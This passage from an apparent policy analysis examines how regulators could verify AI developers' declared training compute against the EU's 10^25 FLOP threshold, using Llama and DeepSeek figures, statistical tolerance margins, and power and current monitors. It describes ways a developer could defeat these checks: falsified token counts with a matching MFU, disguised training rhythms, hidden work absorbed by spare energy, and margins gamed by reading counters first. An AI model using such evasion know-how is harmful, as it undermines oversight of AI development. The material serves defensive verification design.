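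Distillation doesn't explain the 370,000 hours listed for the 1B model, unless handling the stored outputs slowed training down. During pre-training, the model learned from the next-token probabilities produced by two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Running both on all 9 trillion tokens would take 1.4×10^24 FLOP, more than enough to fill the gap, but Meta lists the time spent generating these outputs in a separate column, as 86,000 hours in total for the 1B and 3B models. Those hours are not part of the 370,000, because the card's overall total of 916,000 hours is the sum of 370,000 for the 1B model, 460,000 for the 3B model and 86,000 for the larger models' outputs.

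At full 16-bit speed, the 86,000 hours would be enough to run both larger models on about 2 trillion tokens, so these models probably supplied probabilities for distillation on only part of the training data.

**Low utilization** is the best explanation, and the rest of the Llama family supports it. Implied utilization falls as the models get smaller, from 35% at 405 billion parameters to 25% at 70 billion, 14% at 8 billion, 11% at 3 billion and 5% at 1 billion.

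But slow arithmetic may be only part of the explanation. The 3B model needs 2.6 times as many operations per token as the 1B model, but its training took only 24% more chip-hours. If both trained on 9 trillion tokens, the chips performed an additional 1.07×10^23 FLOP in the additional 90,000 hours, at a healthy 33% of peak. At the same rate, all of the 1B model's training would have taken about 56,000 hours. The remaining 314,000 or so hours do not seem to depend on the model's size.

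Two models are too few to establish a pattern, and the missing hours could have several causes. The chips may have spent most of their time waiting for data or for each other. Or the 370,000 hours may include other jobs, such as fine-tuning or experiments, some of which might count toward the model's total. Meta could settle this by breaking down the hours by job, as a reconciliation statement would require.

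### Whether Model H belongs above the threshold

The Commission may have put Llama 3.2 1B on the correct side of 10^23 FLOP for the wrong reason. Meta made the model by *pruning* (removing parts of) a larger model, then used distillation to recover some of the lost performance. The remaining weights had already been trained as part of the larger model. If that model was Llama 3.1 8B, including its training compute of about 7.2×10^23 FLOP would bring the total to 7.9×10^23.

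The forward passes of the larger models could also be enough. At 40% utilization, the 86,000 hours would amount to 1.2×10^23 FLOP. Assigning half of that to the 1B model would raise its total to 1.3×10^23.

The compute used to train the inherited weights and to run the larger models' forward passes may not count toward the 10^23 threshold, because the threshold uses the Commission's narrower definition of training compute, which covers only direct contributions to parameter updates. One can argue that training the inherited weights contributed directly, but this is harder to argue for the forward passes. Neither argument is relevant to the Commission's calculation, which multiplied chip-hours by an assumed utilization.

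Correcting Model H does not undermine the threshold. At 6.6×10^22 FLOP, it would drop from the highest of the eight examples to the lowest, but the median would fall only from about 1.6×10^23 to 1.4×10^23. The Commission calculated six of the other seven figures from parameters and tokens, and those calculations are sound. The seventh is for Model B, an image generator trained for 200,000 A100-hours. The Commission again assumed 50% utilization, which gives 1.1×10^23 FLOP before rounding. At 46% or less, Model B would be under the threshold too.

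### Results for seven models

The table applies the same comparison to each language model. It converts chip-hours into FLOP using the run's utilization figure where one exists, and the Commission's assumption of 50% otherwise. The ratio is the hardware-based estimate divided by 6ND.

| Model | Chip-hours | 6ND | Implied utilization | Utilization applied | FLOP from chip-hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
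| LLaMA 65B | 1.03 million (A100) | 5.5×10^23 | 47% | 49%, from published speed | 5.7×10^23 | 1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3, pre-training | 2.66 million (H800) | 3.3×10^24 | 35% | 39%, reported | 3.7×10^24 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million (H100) | 3.8×10^25 | 35% | 41%, reported | 4.5×10^25 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.0 million (H100) | 6.3×10^24 | 25% | 50%, assumed | 1.2×10^25 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 million (H100) | 7.2×10^23 | 14% | 50%, assumed | 2.6×10^24 | 3.6 |
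| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.46 million (H100) | 1.7×10^23 | 11% | 50%, assumed | 8.2×10^23 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.37 million (H100) | 6.6×10^22 | 5% | 50%, assumed | 6.6×10^23 | 9.9 |

The two methods agree to within 20% when the utilization figure comes from the run itself, but differ by a factor of two to ten when the figure is assumed. The contrast is partly circular, because two of the three close matches rely on chip-hours calculated from training speed. The four models other than the 70B model are also smaller than the ones that most concern regulators. The 70B model is large enough to matter, however, and its two estimates lie on opposite sides of 10^25 FLOP.

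All seven ratios are above 1, partly because 6ND leaves out attention and chip-hours can include restarts, waiting and other jobs. For the last four models, the assumed utilization was also too high for the published hours. Assuming 10% utilization would have put three of these four ratios below 1.

Erben and colleagues would resolve such differences by comparing the geometric mean of the two estimates, the square root of their product, with the threshold. For Llama 3.2 1B, the mean is 2.1×10^23 FLOP, about three times the architecture-based estimate and a third of the hardware-based one. Averaging is sensible when both methods are equally likely to be wrong, but here the architecture-based estimate uses published parameter and token counts, while the hardware-based one relies on a guess about utilization. The mean includes part of the error from that guess and puts the model over the 10^23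 threshold.

The same study favors hardware-based measurement for regulation. The Llama results are a strong argument for using it only when the developer also supplies measured utilization for the same hours.

### What developers publish now

Few current models could be added to the table, because doing so requires the type of chip, the chip-hours, the utilization, the number of active parameters and the number of tokens. Developers of open models often publish the last two. *ÜberWeb* could calculate 6ND for models in the Qwen3, SmolLM3, Granite and LFM families, for instance, but its table contains no chip-hours with which to check the results. (It also lists a "Llama-3.2-8B", apparently Llama 3.1 8B under the wrong name.)

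Developers often don't disclose even the type of chip they used. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. They searched each model's card, its code repository and any linked paper for signs of the training hardware, and found none for more than 40% of the models. They found signs of NVIDIA chips, the most common kind, for 1,581 of the 3,876 models for which the survey gives a count.

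The survey needed much less disclosure than a reconciliation does. A mention of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming software, was enough to classify a model as trained on NVIDIA chips. A developer could meet that standard without revealing which NVIDIA chip it used, how many, or for how long.

Closed developers disclose less. Epoch AI's database of notable models lists training hardware for only 38% of closed models. Ríos and colleagues point out that the share of developers reporting it directly must be lower, because Epoch also draws on other sources. They found public information linking both OpenAI and Anthropic to NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Neither company discloses which chips trained which model, or how it divided the work among them. Without that information, an outsider can't choose a peak speed for the hardware formula, let alone estimate the chip-hours.

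Older closed models are no easier to check. For GPT-4, Erben and colleagues cite a report by outside analysts that OpenAI used about 25,000 A100s, but calculating the total training compute also requires the length of the run and the utilization. They also note that among companies that had recently released reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared details of its training methods or how it divided its compute.

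DeepSeek's newer models may be harder to check than V3. V3 used only NVIDIA chips, but Ríos and colleagues cite reports that DeepSeek trained V4 on both NVIDIA and Huawei hardware. If so, a hardware-based estimate would need separate hours, peak speeds and utilizations for each type of chip.

Developers probably have the missing records. Erben and colleagues expect any major developer to track its compute spending and efficiency carefully because so much money is involved. A regulator that can request documents could therefore run this comparison on models for which outsiders have neither figure.

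## What agreement or disagreement between the figures proves

Meta's two estimates for Llama 3.1 405B differ by 19%, while DeepSeek's two for V3 agree almost exactly. That does not make DeepSeek's more trustworthy, because DeepSeek seems to have used one training speed to calculate both its chip-hours and its MFU. The usual argument for comparing the two figures runs like this:

1. The declared and metered figures describe the same work.
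2. They rest on independent evidence, so a mistake or a lie in one does not carry over to the other.
3. Honest developers' figures differ only a little.
4. Therefore, figures that match are probably true, and figures that differ widely suggest a false report.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but all three can fail.

### Work missing from both figures

The developer normally decides which jobs belong to a model, and that decision affects both figures. Suppose the developer of the example run also did the reinforcement learning described earlier, which took 1.2×10^24 FLOP, but filed it under another project. The remaining tokens and the remaining chip-hours would both give 9.0×10^24 FLOP, but the true total is 1.02×10^25, which is over the European threshold. The omission could be honest if separate teams ran the two stages and kept separate records.

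Comparing the two figures can't reveal work that is missing from both. To find such work, the regulator needs an account of everything the site's chips did.

### Why the developer's own MFU adds nothing

The evidence is often not independent either, because developers normally calculate MFU from 6ND, the same formula as the declared figure. Multiplying the chip-hours by that MFU only returns 6ND:

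chip-seconds × peak speed × (6ND ÷ (chip-seconds × peak speed)) = 6ND.

The chip-seconds and the peak speed cancel out. If the developer doubled the reported hours, the MFU would halve and the answer would stay the same. A developer can't fail this test, so passing it is no evidence that N and D are correct. The regulator can only check whether the MFU is believable. Erben and colleagues consider 20% to 60% typical, so a threefold error could go unnoticed.

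The same circularity hides honest mistakes. In NVIDIA's 288-GPU job, multiplying the chip-hours by the reported MFU would have reproduced the faulty formula's inflated total, and only the chips' counters revealed the error.

A utilization figure adds information only if someone measures it without using the formula. Pedersen and colleagues checked the counters against matrix multiplications, for which the correct count is known exactly. They ran 500 multiplications of random sizes for each combination of chip and number format they tested. After a correction for padding, the counters came within two percentage points of the true utilization in at least 95% of cases for every combination.

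The counters and reported MFU matched less closely in real training, with a correlation of only 0.53 across the 608 production jobs. It rose to 0.78 when the engineers removed 82 jobs affected by the two formula errors. Jobs on 1,024 GPUs had an average MFU of 35% and an average discrepancy of 4.1 percentage points, equivalent to about 12% of their FLOP. That discrepancy is too large to show whether a run as close to the threshold as the example crossed it. The correlation was much higher in the 6,144-GPU run, at 0.977 across its 174 jobs.

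The developer controls the chips that contain the counters, so the counters protect better against mistakes than against fraud. Having someone else collect the readings would help. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence already collects the readings this method needs, but it does so through software on the owner's machines.

*Thomson* (2026), a developer's report on a family of language models, applies the European method. It converts about 88,000 chip-hours on NVIDIA's B200 into 4.6×10^23 FLOP for the larger model, using utilization measured while training the smaller one. It then presents the parameter formula as an "independent estimate", but the estimate is independent only if the utilization measurement did not rely on that formula.

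The utilization is worth checking in any case. At peak speed those chips could have performed 7.1×10^23 FLOP, so the average utilization was 65%, three times what Reflection reported for Beam on similar chips. The developer may have measured how long the chips were busy instead of how much arithmetic they did. Whatever the explanation, the model's legal status is the same, because even at peak speed the chips would have performed far fewer than 10^25 FLOP.

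### An honest mismatch and a dishonest match

Imagine an honest developer who carried out the example run with full recomputation on texts of 8,192 tokens. It declares 9.0×10^24 FLOP, but the chips' counters show 1.44×10^25, which is 60% more. The difference consists of:

- recomputation: 3.4×10^24 FLOP
- the abandoned branch: 8.6×10^23
- redone steps: 3.6×10^23
- attention, which 6ND leaves out: 7.6×10^23

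The declared figure should have included the compute used for attention in productive training, but the developer has a reasonable case for excluding everything else. Only a small part of the 60% gap is a mistake, and none of it is a deliberate misstatement.

A dishonest developer with the same model and chips could make the figures match by falsifying only the number of tokens. For example, it trains on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 1.35×10^25 FLOP, but declares 10 trillion, which would take 9.0×10^24. At a true utilization of 40%, the training takes 9.4 million chip-hours, and the developer reports all of them truthfully. It divides its false FLOP total by what the chips could have done at peak speed in that time and reports the result, 27%, as its MFU. Multiplying the chips' peak output by 27% then gives exactly the declared total. The 27% attracts no attention either, because NVIDIA's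 own jobs averaged 25%.

How much a match should reassure a regulator depends on how often each kind of developer would produce one:

odds of honesty after a match = odds before × (chance of a match if honest ÷ chance of a match if dishonest).

If a dishonest developer can always produce a match, a match is no more likely to come from an honest developer than from a dishonest one, so it can't raise the odds that the developer is honest. It may even lower them slightly, because honest records are untidy and don't always match. A regulator who investigated every large gap and accepted every match would investigate honest developers whose records left a large gap and accept false figures from dishonest developers who had produced a match.

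An independent measurement of utilization changes the result. At the true utilization of 40%, the chip-hours amount to 1.35×10^25 FLOP, and the dishonest developer has to explain why this is 4.5×10^24 more than it declared. It could claim recomputation, failures or abandoned branches, but each claim would need its own false records.

Chips can execute more operations than training requires, for the reasons above, but not fewer. If the metered figure is below the declared one, the formula overcounts, the log is incomplete, or some of the work took place elsewhere. None of these is evidence that the developer is hiding training to stay under a threshold, although a developer might leave a log incomplete to hide something else.

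### How far a provider's own documents can go

Erben and colleagues consider this kind of comparison highly feasible for the European Commission. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand the records that providers must keep. Erben and colleagues would treat estimates as evidence of non-compliance if they differ by more than a factor of ten or contradict the provider's other disclosures.

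As they acknowledge, the method can't detect fraudulent reporting, because direct verification would require the regulator or a trusted third party to access the hardware. The dishonest developer above would pass easily. A threshold of a factor of ten is also very generous, since a provider could declare a run of 8×10^25 FLOP as 9×10^24 and the discrepancy would still fall below it.

They reply that under-reporting gets harder with each additional method that has to agree. For example, providers must already document training time and known or estimated energy consumption, and a regulator could make its own estimate of chip-hours from the energy figure.

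This is a good argument, but its strength depends on what the extra sources measure. Training time, energy use and the number of chips are all evidence about chip-hours. The dishonest developer reported its chip-hours accurately, so all three would support its account. A regulator would learn more from one record of how many tokens the software processed than from any number of confirmations of the electricity bill. Before asking for another document, a regulator should therefore work out which quantity in the calculation is still unchecked.

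### Evidence from outside the developer

Some sources don't depend on the developer's account, or depend on it less. They differ in what they could confirm.

| Source | What it could confirm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company's records | Chip-hours rented | Utilization and the purpose of the work |
| Benchmark results | Rough scale of training | Differences of less than several-fold |
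| Whistleblowers | Any item, including an intention to deceive | Anything the staff don't know or won't reveal |
| Re-running sampled work | That the sampled steps happened as described, and how many operations they took | Work the developer never declared |
| Energy meter | An upper limit on operations | Most of the range that matters near a threshold |
| Training detector | When chips were probably training | How much training they did |

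Cloud records are technically the easiest of these to obtain, but Erben and colleagues point out that about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe. To get records from those, the Commission would need to enforce European law abroad or get help from other governments. They suggest a voluntary version, in which developers ask their cloud companies for records as proof of compliance. A compliant developer would have a good reason to do so.

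**Benchmark results** could in theory show how much compute a model used. A model's error predicts its test scores, so a regulator could estimate the error from the scores, then use scaling laws to estimate the compute. Erben and colleagues suggest this for spot checks on models that seem clearly below the threshold, but the method is far too imprecise for a close case. Kaplan and colleagues found that error falls roughly as compute to the power of −0.05, so the dishonest developer's extra 50% of compute would reduce the model's error by only 2%, and better data could reduce it by as much. A distilled model would also appear to have used much more compute than its own training did.

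Whistleblowing requires no new technology. A European directive already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and Erben and colleagues want the protection to cover staff at cloud companies as well as AI developers. To keep the false token count above hidden, everyone who knew how much data the model was trained on would have to stay silent.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent layers of verification: whistleblowing, interviews, intelligence work, security features in chips, network taps and physical sensors. It describes the layers that rely on people as the most readily available, though their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. It predicts that developers will be able to get around the technical layers until research advances substantially.

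Re-running sampled work would test the token count directly. Under schemes like Shavit's, the dishonest developer, who trained on 15 trillion tokens but declared 10 trillion, would have to supply a chain of saved models that leads from the first step to the last in only 10 trillion. Inspectors who re-ran a segment that skipped some of the training would not be able to reproduce its result.

Checking can take little compute, at least for inference. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) estimates that re-running random samples would take about 0.001% of the daily compute of a service the size of OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to many different models, or 0.16% on a pessimistic estimate. Those figures don't carry over to training, but they are relevant to generating text for a model's own reinforcement learning, which is also inference.

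Re-running is useful only if the developer can't rewrite the records first. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a device that would record a digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. An auditor could later demand the original data and check it against the fingerprint. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. The device would not replay the work and would record only traffic at the edge of the site, so its main purpose is to stop an operator from secretly exporting the results of undeclared work.

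### Can an energy meter count operations?

Every operation uses energy, and a meter on the power cable doesn't depend on the developer's chips or software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computation such a meter could miss. But the energy per operation varies. On an A100, they measured a range from 0.8 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit arithmetic on zeros to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit arithmetic on the most demanding values.

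Suppose the regulator knows that the declared work really ran, and that it ran in 16-bit format. The cost per operation still ranges from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. If the declared work was cheap, the developer could spend the leftover energy on something else and the total would still look honest. As a share of what the chip could do at peak speed, the most that could be hidden is

(u × (highest − lowest cost of declared work) + uncertainty in idle power) ÷ lowest cost of hidden work,

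where u is the share of peak capacity that the declared work uses. The idle power term comes to 0.13 picojoules per operation. The cheapest hidden work, in 8-bit format, costs 0.51. At the example run's utilization of 40%, the limit is

(0.4 × 1.09 + 0.13) ÷ 0.51 = 1.11,

or nearly three times the declared work. (The hidden work also has to fit into the chip's spare time, but 8-bit arithmetic is fast enough for that here.)

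This is a worst case that perhaps no real schedule could reach. But Kimpson and colleagues ran a schedule that hid work using 41% of the chip's capacity behind declared work using 22%, so the meter would have missed almost twice the declared amount.

The worst-case limit on hidden work falls from 116% of capacity to 5.9% if the regulator can re-run the declared work to measure its energy use, observe the chip's clock speed, assume that hidden work resembles the two kinds of transformer layer in the experiment, and rule out a cold, idle chip. But no method of observing the clock independently is ready for use, and without one, re-running the work lowers the limit very little. Even if every condition is met, a run at 40% utilization could hide work equal to about 12% of the declared work. For the example run, that is 1.1×10^24 FLOP, just enough to take it over the threshold.

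All of these measurements come from A100s, and from the chip's own energy counter rather than an external meter. A real site has thousands of chips with shared power supplies and cooling, which would probably make the limit looser.

### Detecting training from power and current

Two studies from late 2026 had much better results with an easier problem, which is to detect whether training is happening at all.

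In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm of training in a site's total power use. Chips that train a model together alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in step. The researchers simulated a data centre and wrote software that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In five-minute samples, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1% of samples without a large training run. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

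They also tested eight ways of disguising training, and only one substantially defeated the software. In its strongest form it hid 73% of the five-minute samples, but the software still caught 87% of the runs disguised this way within a day. In an experiment with a small model, the disguise also required 93% more compute to reach the same result, so a developer trying to hide a run would make it much larger.

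The software detects a regular rhythm, which other work can also produce, and it has not been tested in a real data centre. It can't measure the size of a run, for which the study refers to the energy method. If the developer has already declared a run, the software could at most confirm when training started and stopped, which is a check on the chip-hours.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* used real hardware, though only a single H200 and a model with 168 million parameters. A clamp around the power cable recorded 23.4 hours of current. Software that had learned only from permitted work (idling and answering queries) flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training. When run as a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and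 raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

An alarm means only that the current looked unlike that of the declared work. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during computing unrelated to AI, and it also flagged a training job that discarded every update. The monitor can fail without warning if the recordings of permitted work include training. When full fine-tuning made up 7% of those recordings, the monitor completely missed a separate fine-tuning job.

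The monitor is poorly suited to disputes over a declared total. At a site that openly trains models, the recordings of permitted work would have to include training, so the monitor would probably classify additional training as permitted too.

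## Setting a tolerable margin of discrepancy

A regulator needs a rule for which gaps between metered and declared compute to investigate, even though an honest developer's figures can differ by 60% and a dishonest developer's can match. The *tolerance margin* is the largest discrepancy the regulator accepts without further inquiry. European documents already contain three numbers that resemble such a margin, though each measures something different: 30%, a factor of two and a factor of ten.

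### 30%, a factor of two and a factor of ten

The European Commission's 30% margin limits the error in a single estimate. A provider may use any method as long as, in its best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If the example run's developer declares 9.0×10^24 FLOP, the true amount could be between 6.3×10^24 and 1.17×10^25. The Commission allows this much error because precise estimates can be hard to make, for instance before training has finished. The allowance stays the same once the developer has complete records of the run, although this difficulty has mostly gone by then.

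Erben and colleagues take the factor of two from earlier research, which found that the two methods of estimating differed by no more than this even when the researchers had to guess some of the inputs. A developer with its own records has less to guess, so its two figures ought to be closer.

Erben and colleagues would treat a tenfold gap as evidence of non-compliance. They don't derive this threshold from data. They intend it to be implausibly large for an honest developer, but the published figures for Llama 3.2 1B differ by a factor of 9.9, assuming 50% utilization.

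The 30% rule by itself allows two estimates of the same compute to differ by almost a factor of two. If the true amount is 9.1×10^24 FLOP, estimates of 7.0×10^24 and 1.3×10^25 are both acceptable, because adding 30% to the first or subtracting 30% from the second gives 9.1×10^24. The second estimate is 1.3 ÷ 0.7 = 1.86 times the first, and they lie on opposite sides of the European threshold. A regulator who expected two honest estimates to agree within 30% would flag some providers whose estimates both met the Commission's standard.

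Following the measuring guidance in Erben and colleagues' study would mean using the harmonic mean of the two estimates, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here it gives exactly 9.1×10^24, the true amount, while the ordinary average gives 1.0×10^25. But the harmonic mean is always less than twice the smaller estimate, so a developer who falsely declared 5.0×10^24 would stay under the threshold however much computation its chips had performed. Averaging can reduce honest error, but it is a bad way to resolve an unexplained discrepancy.

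### Separating bias from random error

Part of the gap between honest metered and declared figures is bias, which has a known cause and direction, so the regulator can correct for it. The rest is random error, which can push the ratio up or down and can't be predicted for a particular run. Only random error should determine the margin. If the regulator tolerated gaps of 60% because the example run has one, a developer with no recomputation, failures or abandoned branches could hide 60% more training.

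Logarithms make the arithmetic easier, because the causes multiply. Let

r = ln(metered compute ÷ declared compute).

When the figures match, r is 0. When the metered figure is 10% higher than the declared one, r is about 0.10, and when it is twice as high, r is 0.69. For the example run with full recomputation and texts of 8,192 tokens, the known causes add up as follows.

| Cause of bias | Multiplies the ratio by | Adds to r |
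|---|---|---|
| Full recomputation | 1.333 | 0.288 |
| Redone steps and the abandoned branch | 1.136 | 0.128 |
| Attention, which 6ND leaves out | 1.056 | 0.054 |
| **Total** | **1.60** | **0.470** |

The honest value of r for this run is therefore 0.47, not 0. Padding would add another 0.02 or 0.03.

The right corrections depend on how the regulator got the metered figure. If the regulator converted chip-hours with a correctly calculated MFU instead of reading the chips' counters, deducting recomputation would wrongly remove a quarter of the total, because MFU already excludes recomputation.

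The attention correction also varies. The *Beam Model Technical Report* states that attention took only about 2% of the operations in the main training phase of Reflection's Beam model, which used software that compared tokens only within the same document. With such software, a correction based on the full length of each training sequence would be too large if the sequences contained several short documents.

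Utilization can change a great deal between phases, too. Beam's MFU was 21% in the main phase but 13.7% on texts of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% on texts of 512,000. Applying the 21% to the chip-hours of the last phase would overstate the result 2.7 times. (Part of the decline may come from the way Reflection calculates MFU. It leaves out attention, which takes up more of the work as texts get longer.)

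Mistakes in the FLOP formula, like those that Pedersen and colleagues found at NVIDIA, are also bias. But fixing the formula doesn't always close the gap. In the 288-GPU job, the corrected MFU was still 28% below the counters' figure.

The error that remains after these corrections is random. It is usually measured by the standard deviation. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of results fall within one standard deviation of the average. The next table gives an illustrative error budget for the example run, and only its first line is based on measurements. At the run's hardware utilization of 53%, the counters' accuracy in Pedersen and colleagues' controlled tests amounts to a standard deviation of about 2%.

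| Source of random error | Standard deviation of r | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization counters | 0.02 | Controlled tests |
| Share of the work that was recomputation | 0.02 | Assumed |
| Hours assigned to redone steps and the abandoned branch | 0.01 | Assumed error of about 10% in those hours |
| Attention and padding | 0.01 | Assumed |
| **Combined** | **0.03** | Square root of the sum of squares |

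The combined figure is smaller than the sum because independent errors partly cancel. If all the errors had the same sign, the total could be as high as 0.06.

Real jobs look worse than this. NVIDIA's jobs on 1,024 GPUs had an average discrepancy equivalent to 12% of their FLOP, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.15, although some of that is uncorrected bias. The 23-model comparison, which relied on published figures, suggests a standard deviation near 0.4. A regulator needs to know which of these situations it is in to pick a sensible margin.

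### False alarms and missed cases

The regulator calculates the average r expected for the run if the developer's declaration is honest, adds 1.645 standard deviations, and flags the run if its r exceeds the total. If r is normally distributed across honest runs, the test will raise false alarms on 5% of them.

The regulator will also miss some runs with undeclared training. If the developer did k times as much training as it declared, then

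chance of a flag = Φ(ln k ÷ standard deviation − 1.645),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Take a developer that did 30% more than it declared, so that ln k is 0.262. With a standard deviation of 0.10, the expression in brackets is 0.98 and the chance of a flag is 84%. With a standard deviation of 0.30, it is −0.77 and the chance falls to 22%.

| Standard deviation of r | Excess over the honest average that triggers a flag | Chance of catching 11% more training | 30% more | 50% more |
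|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 5% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.10 | 18% | 28% | 84% | 99% |
| 0.15 | 28% | 17% | 54% | 85% |
| 0.30 | 64% | 10% | 22% | 38% |

The example run, at 9.0×10^24 FLOP, would reach the European threshold with 11% more compute. The dishonest developer in the previous section concealed an extra 50%.

A regulator could lower the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% by setting the margin at 2.326 standard deviations instead of 1.645. With a standard deviation of 0.10, however, it would then detect a run that used 30% more compute than declared only 62% of the time. The choice depends partly on how many inquiries its staff can handle. Erben and colleagues cite aggressive projections under which hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 FLOP by 2026, and warn that the authorities could run short of capacity. Checking 200 honest runs at the 5% level would produce about ten needless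 inquiries.

A flag is also weaker evidence than the 5% false-positive rate suggests. Suppose a regulator checks 100 runs, and in five of them the developer used 30% more training compute than it declared. With a standard deviation of 0.10, the test would flag about four of those five runs and about five of the 95 honestly declared ones, so more than half of the flagged runs would be honestly declared. With a standard deviation of 0.30, it would flag about five honestly declared runs and only one under-declared run. A flag therefore justifies asking for records but not imposing a penalty.

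### What the test assumes

The calculation assumes that honest errors follow a bell curve, and NVIDIA's 608 jobs offer a rough check. Their reported MFU differed from the counters by 6.2 percentage points on average. A bell curve centred on zero with that average difference would put about 20% of the jobs more than 10 points off. The actual share was 21.8%, or 16.7% without the 82 jobs affected by known formula errors. The fit is therefore good for ordinary discrepancies.

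A bell curve is a poor fit for extreme errors. The 288-GPU job was off by 29 points, which the curve predicts for fewer than one in 4,000 jobs. Large honest errors are evidently more common than that, so a regulator that widened the margin to reduce false alarms would get more of them than it expected. However, the two formula errors that Pedersen and colleagues describe in most detail both overstated the FLOP. In a declaration, they would have made r too low, and the test would not have flagged them.

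The regulator also has to know the average discrepancy to expect from an honest declaration of the particular run. If it assumed that everyone uses full recomputation, a developer that used none could do a third more training than it declared without its discrepancy looking unusual. The average should come from the developer's reconciliation statement, with evidence for each deduction, because an invented deduction would raise the average and hide the extra training.

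Finally, the probabilities in the table hold only if the undeclared training appears in the metered figure and not in the declared one. They do not apply if the developer filed the work under another project or calculated the MFU from its own declaration.

### The example run

The 30% band around the example run's declared figure contains the threshold, as does the band around any declared figure between 7.7×10^24 and 1.43×10^25 FLOP. The annex to the Commission's guidelines gives no special rule for such cases. Suppose the example run's true total is 1.1×10^25. The error in the declared 9.0×10^24 is then 22% of that figure, so the provider has met the accuracy standard, but its model is still over the threshold. The 30% margin may excuse an inaccurate estimate, but nothing in the annex suggests that it raises the threshold to 1.3×10^25.

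The statistical test doesn't easily settle the case either. An honest developer's counters should show about 1.44×10^25 FLOP. With a standard deviation of 0.10, the regulator would flag the run only above 1.70×10^25, which would allow 1.06×10^25 FLOP of productive training. A standard deviation of 0.15, which NVIDIA's jobs suggest, would allow 1.15×10^25.

To catch an 11% excess four times out of five, the regulator needs a standard deviation of about 0.04 or less. The illustrative budget meets that limit, but the data from real jobs do not. Correcting the declared figure to include attention makes detection harder, because it raises the figure to 9.5×10^24 FLOP and shrinks the distance to the threshold to about 5%. Even with a standard deviation of 0.03, the regulator would catch an excess that small only about half the time.

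For a run this close to the threshold, no margin can replace an item-by-item check of the records. The test is much more useful for a declared total of 5×10^24 FLOP, where a developer would have to hide as much training as it declared to cross the threshold unnoticed.

### Choosing a type of margin

A fixed margin, such as 30% for every run, is easy to publish and apply, but it doesn't account for how close a declared figure is to the European threshold. If a developer declares 2×10^24 FLOP, the actual compute could be four times that and still be under the threshold. If it declares 9.0×10^24, an understatement of about 11% is enough to change the model's status.

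The regulator could instead make the margin tighter near the threshold. It would subtract the documented differences from the metered figure, raise what remains by 1.645 standard deviations, and inquire further if the result exceeded 10^25. With a standard deviation of 0.30, it would inquire about every run above 6.1×10^24 FLOP. That cutoff would rise to 8.5×10^24 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and to 9.5×10^24 with 0.03. Developers would have an incentive to keep better records, because they could then train closer to the threshold without an inquiry. However, honest developers near the threshold would face questions more often than under a fixed margin.

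This design also stops a developer from escaping scrutiny by declaring a much lower number, if the regulator compares the corrected metered figure with the threshold. Under a fixed margin of a factor of two, by contrast, a developer whose true total was 1.1×10^25 FLOP could declare 6×10^24 and pass.

Margins can also be one-sided, as in the test above. A developer trying to stay under a threshold would declare too little compute, so only a metered figure that is too high suggests evasion. If the regulator split its 5% false-alarm rate between both directions, it would need 1.96 standard deviations instead of 1.645. At a standard deviation of 0.10, its chance of catching a developer that used 30% more compute than it declared would then fall from 84% to 75%. The regulator should still ask about a metered figure that is too low, but can treat it as a problem with the records.

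A margin for each run also lets unexplained compute accumulate across runs. Suppose a developer carries out ten runs like the example and has unexplained compute equal to 10% of the declared amount in each. The total is 9.0×10^24 FLOP, as much as another run of the same size. Regulators could limit the yearly total, much as nuclear inspectors add up small amounts of unaccounted-for material. Scher and Thiergart's method of accounting for a whole data centre already includes such a limit on unverified chip time.

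Adding up the gaps across runs also makes concealment easier to detect. With a standard deviation of 0.10, a developer that conceals 10% in one run has a 24% chance of being flagged. If it conceals 10% in each of ten runs and the regulator tests the average of r, the chance rises to 91%, because random errors largely cancel out. Testing the average is also fairer, since testing ten runs separately would give an honest developer a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. But averaging does not reduce bias. If the same small mistake in a formula affects all ten runs, it remains in full in the average, and the regulator may flag an honest developer.

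It seems most sensible to combine a one-sided test that gets stricter near the threshold with a separate limit on each developer's unexplained total. The fixed 30% margin is simpler, but it is in effect loosest where accuracy matters most.

### Developers who aim for the edge

Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators or standards bodies publish tolerable error margins and guidance on how to estimate compute. Honest developers need to know what accuracy to aim for, but a dishonest developer can use a published margin to work out how much compute it can hide.

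The probabilities in the table assume that the developer can't foresee the random error, but it probably can, because it can read the chips' counters before it declares anything. Suppose the regulator would flag the example run above 1.70×10^25 FLOP. A developer that has done extra training reads 1.68×10^25 on its counters and declares 9.0×10^24. It faces no risk from that test. If the counters read 1.75×10^25, it can raise the declared figure slightly or invent a few more redone steps.

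There are several ways to make this harder:

- The regulator could require the declaration before the developer sees the final metered total. This would work only if somebody else collected the readings, since the developer could otherwise add them up itself.
- It could check some runs at random even when they fall inside the margin. The developer could then no longer count on avoiding questions by staying just below the line.
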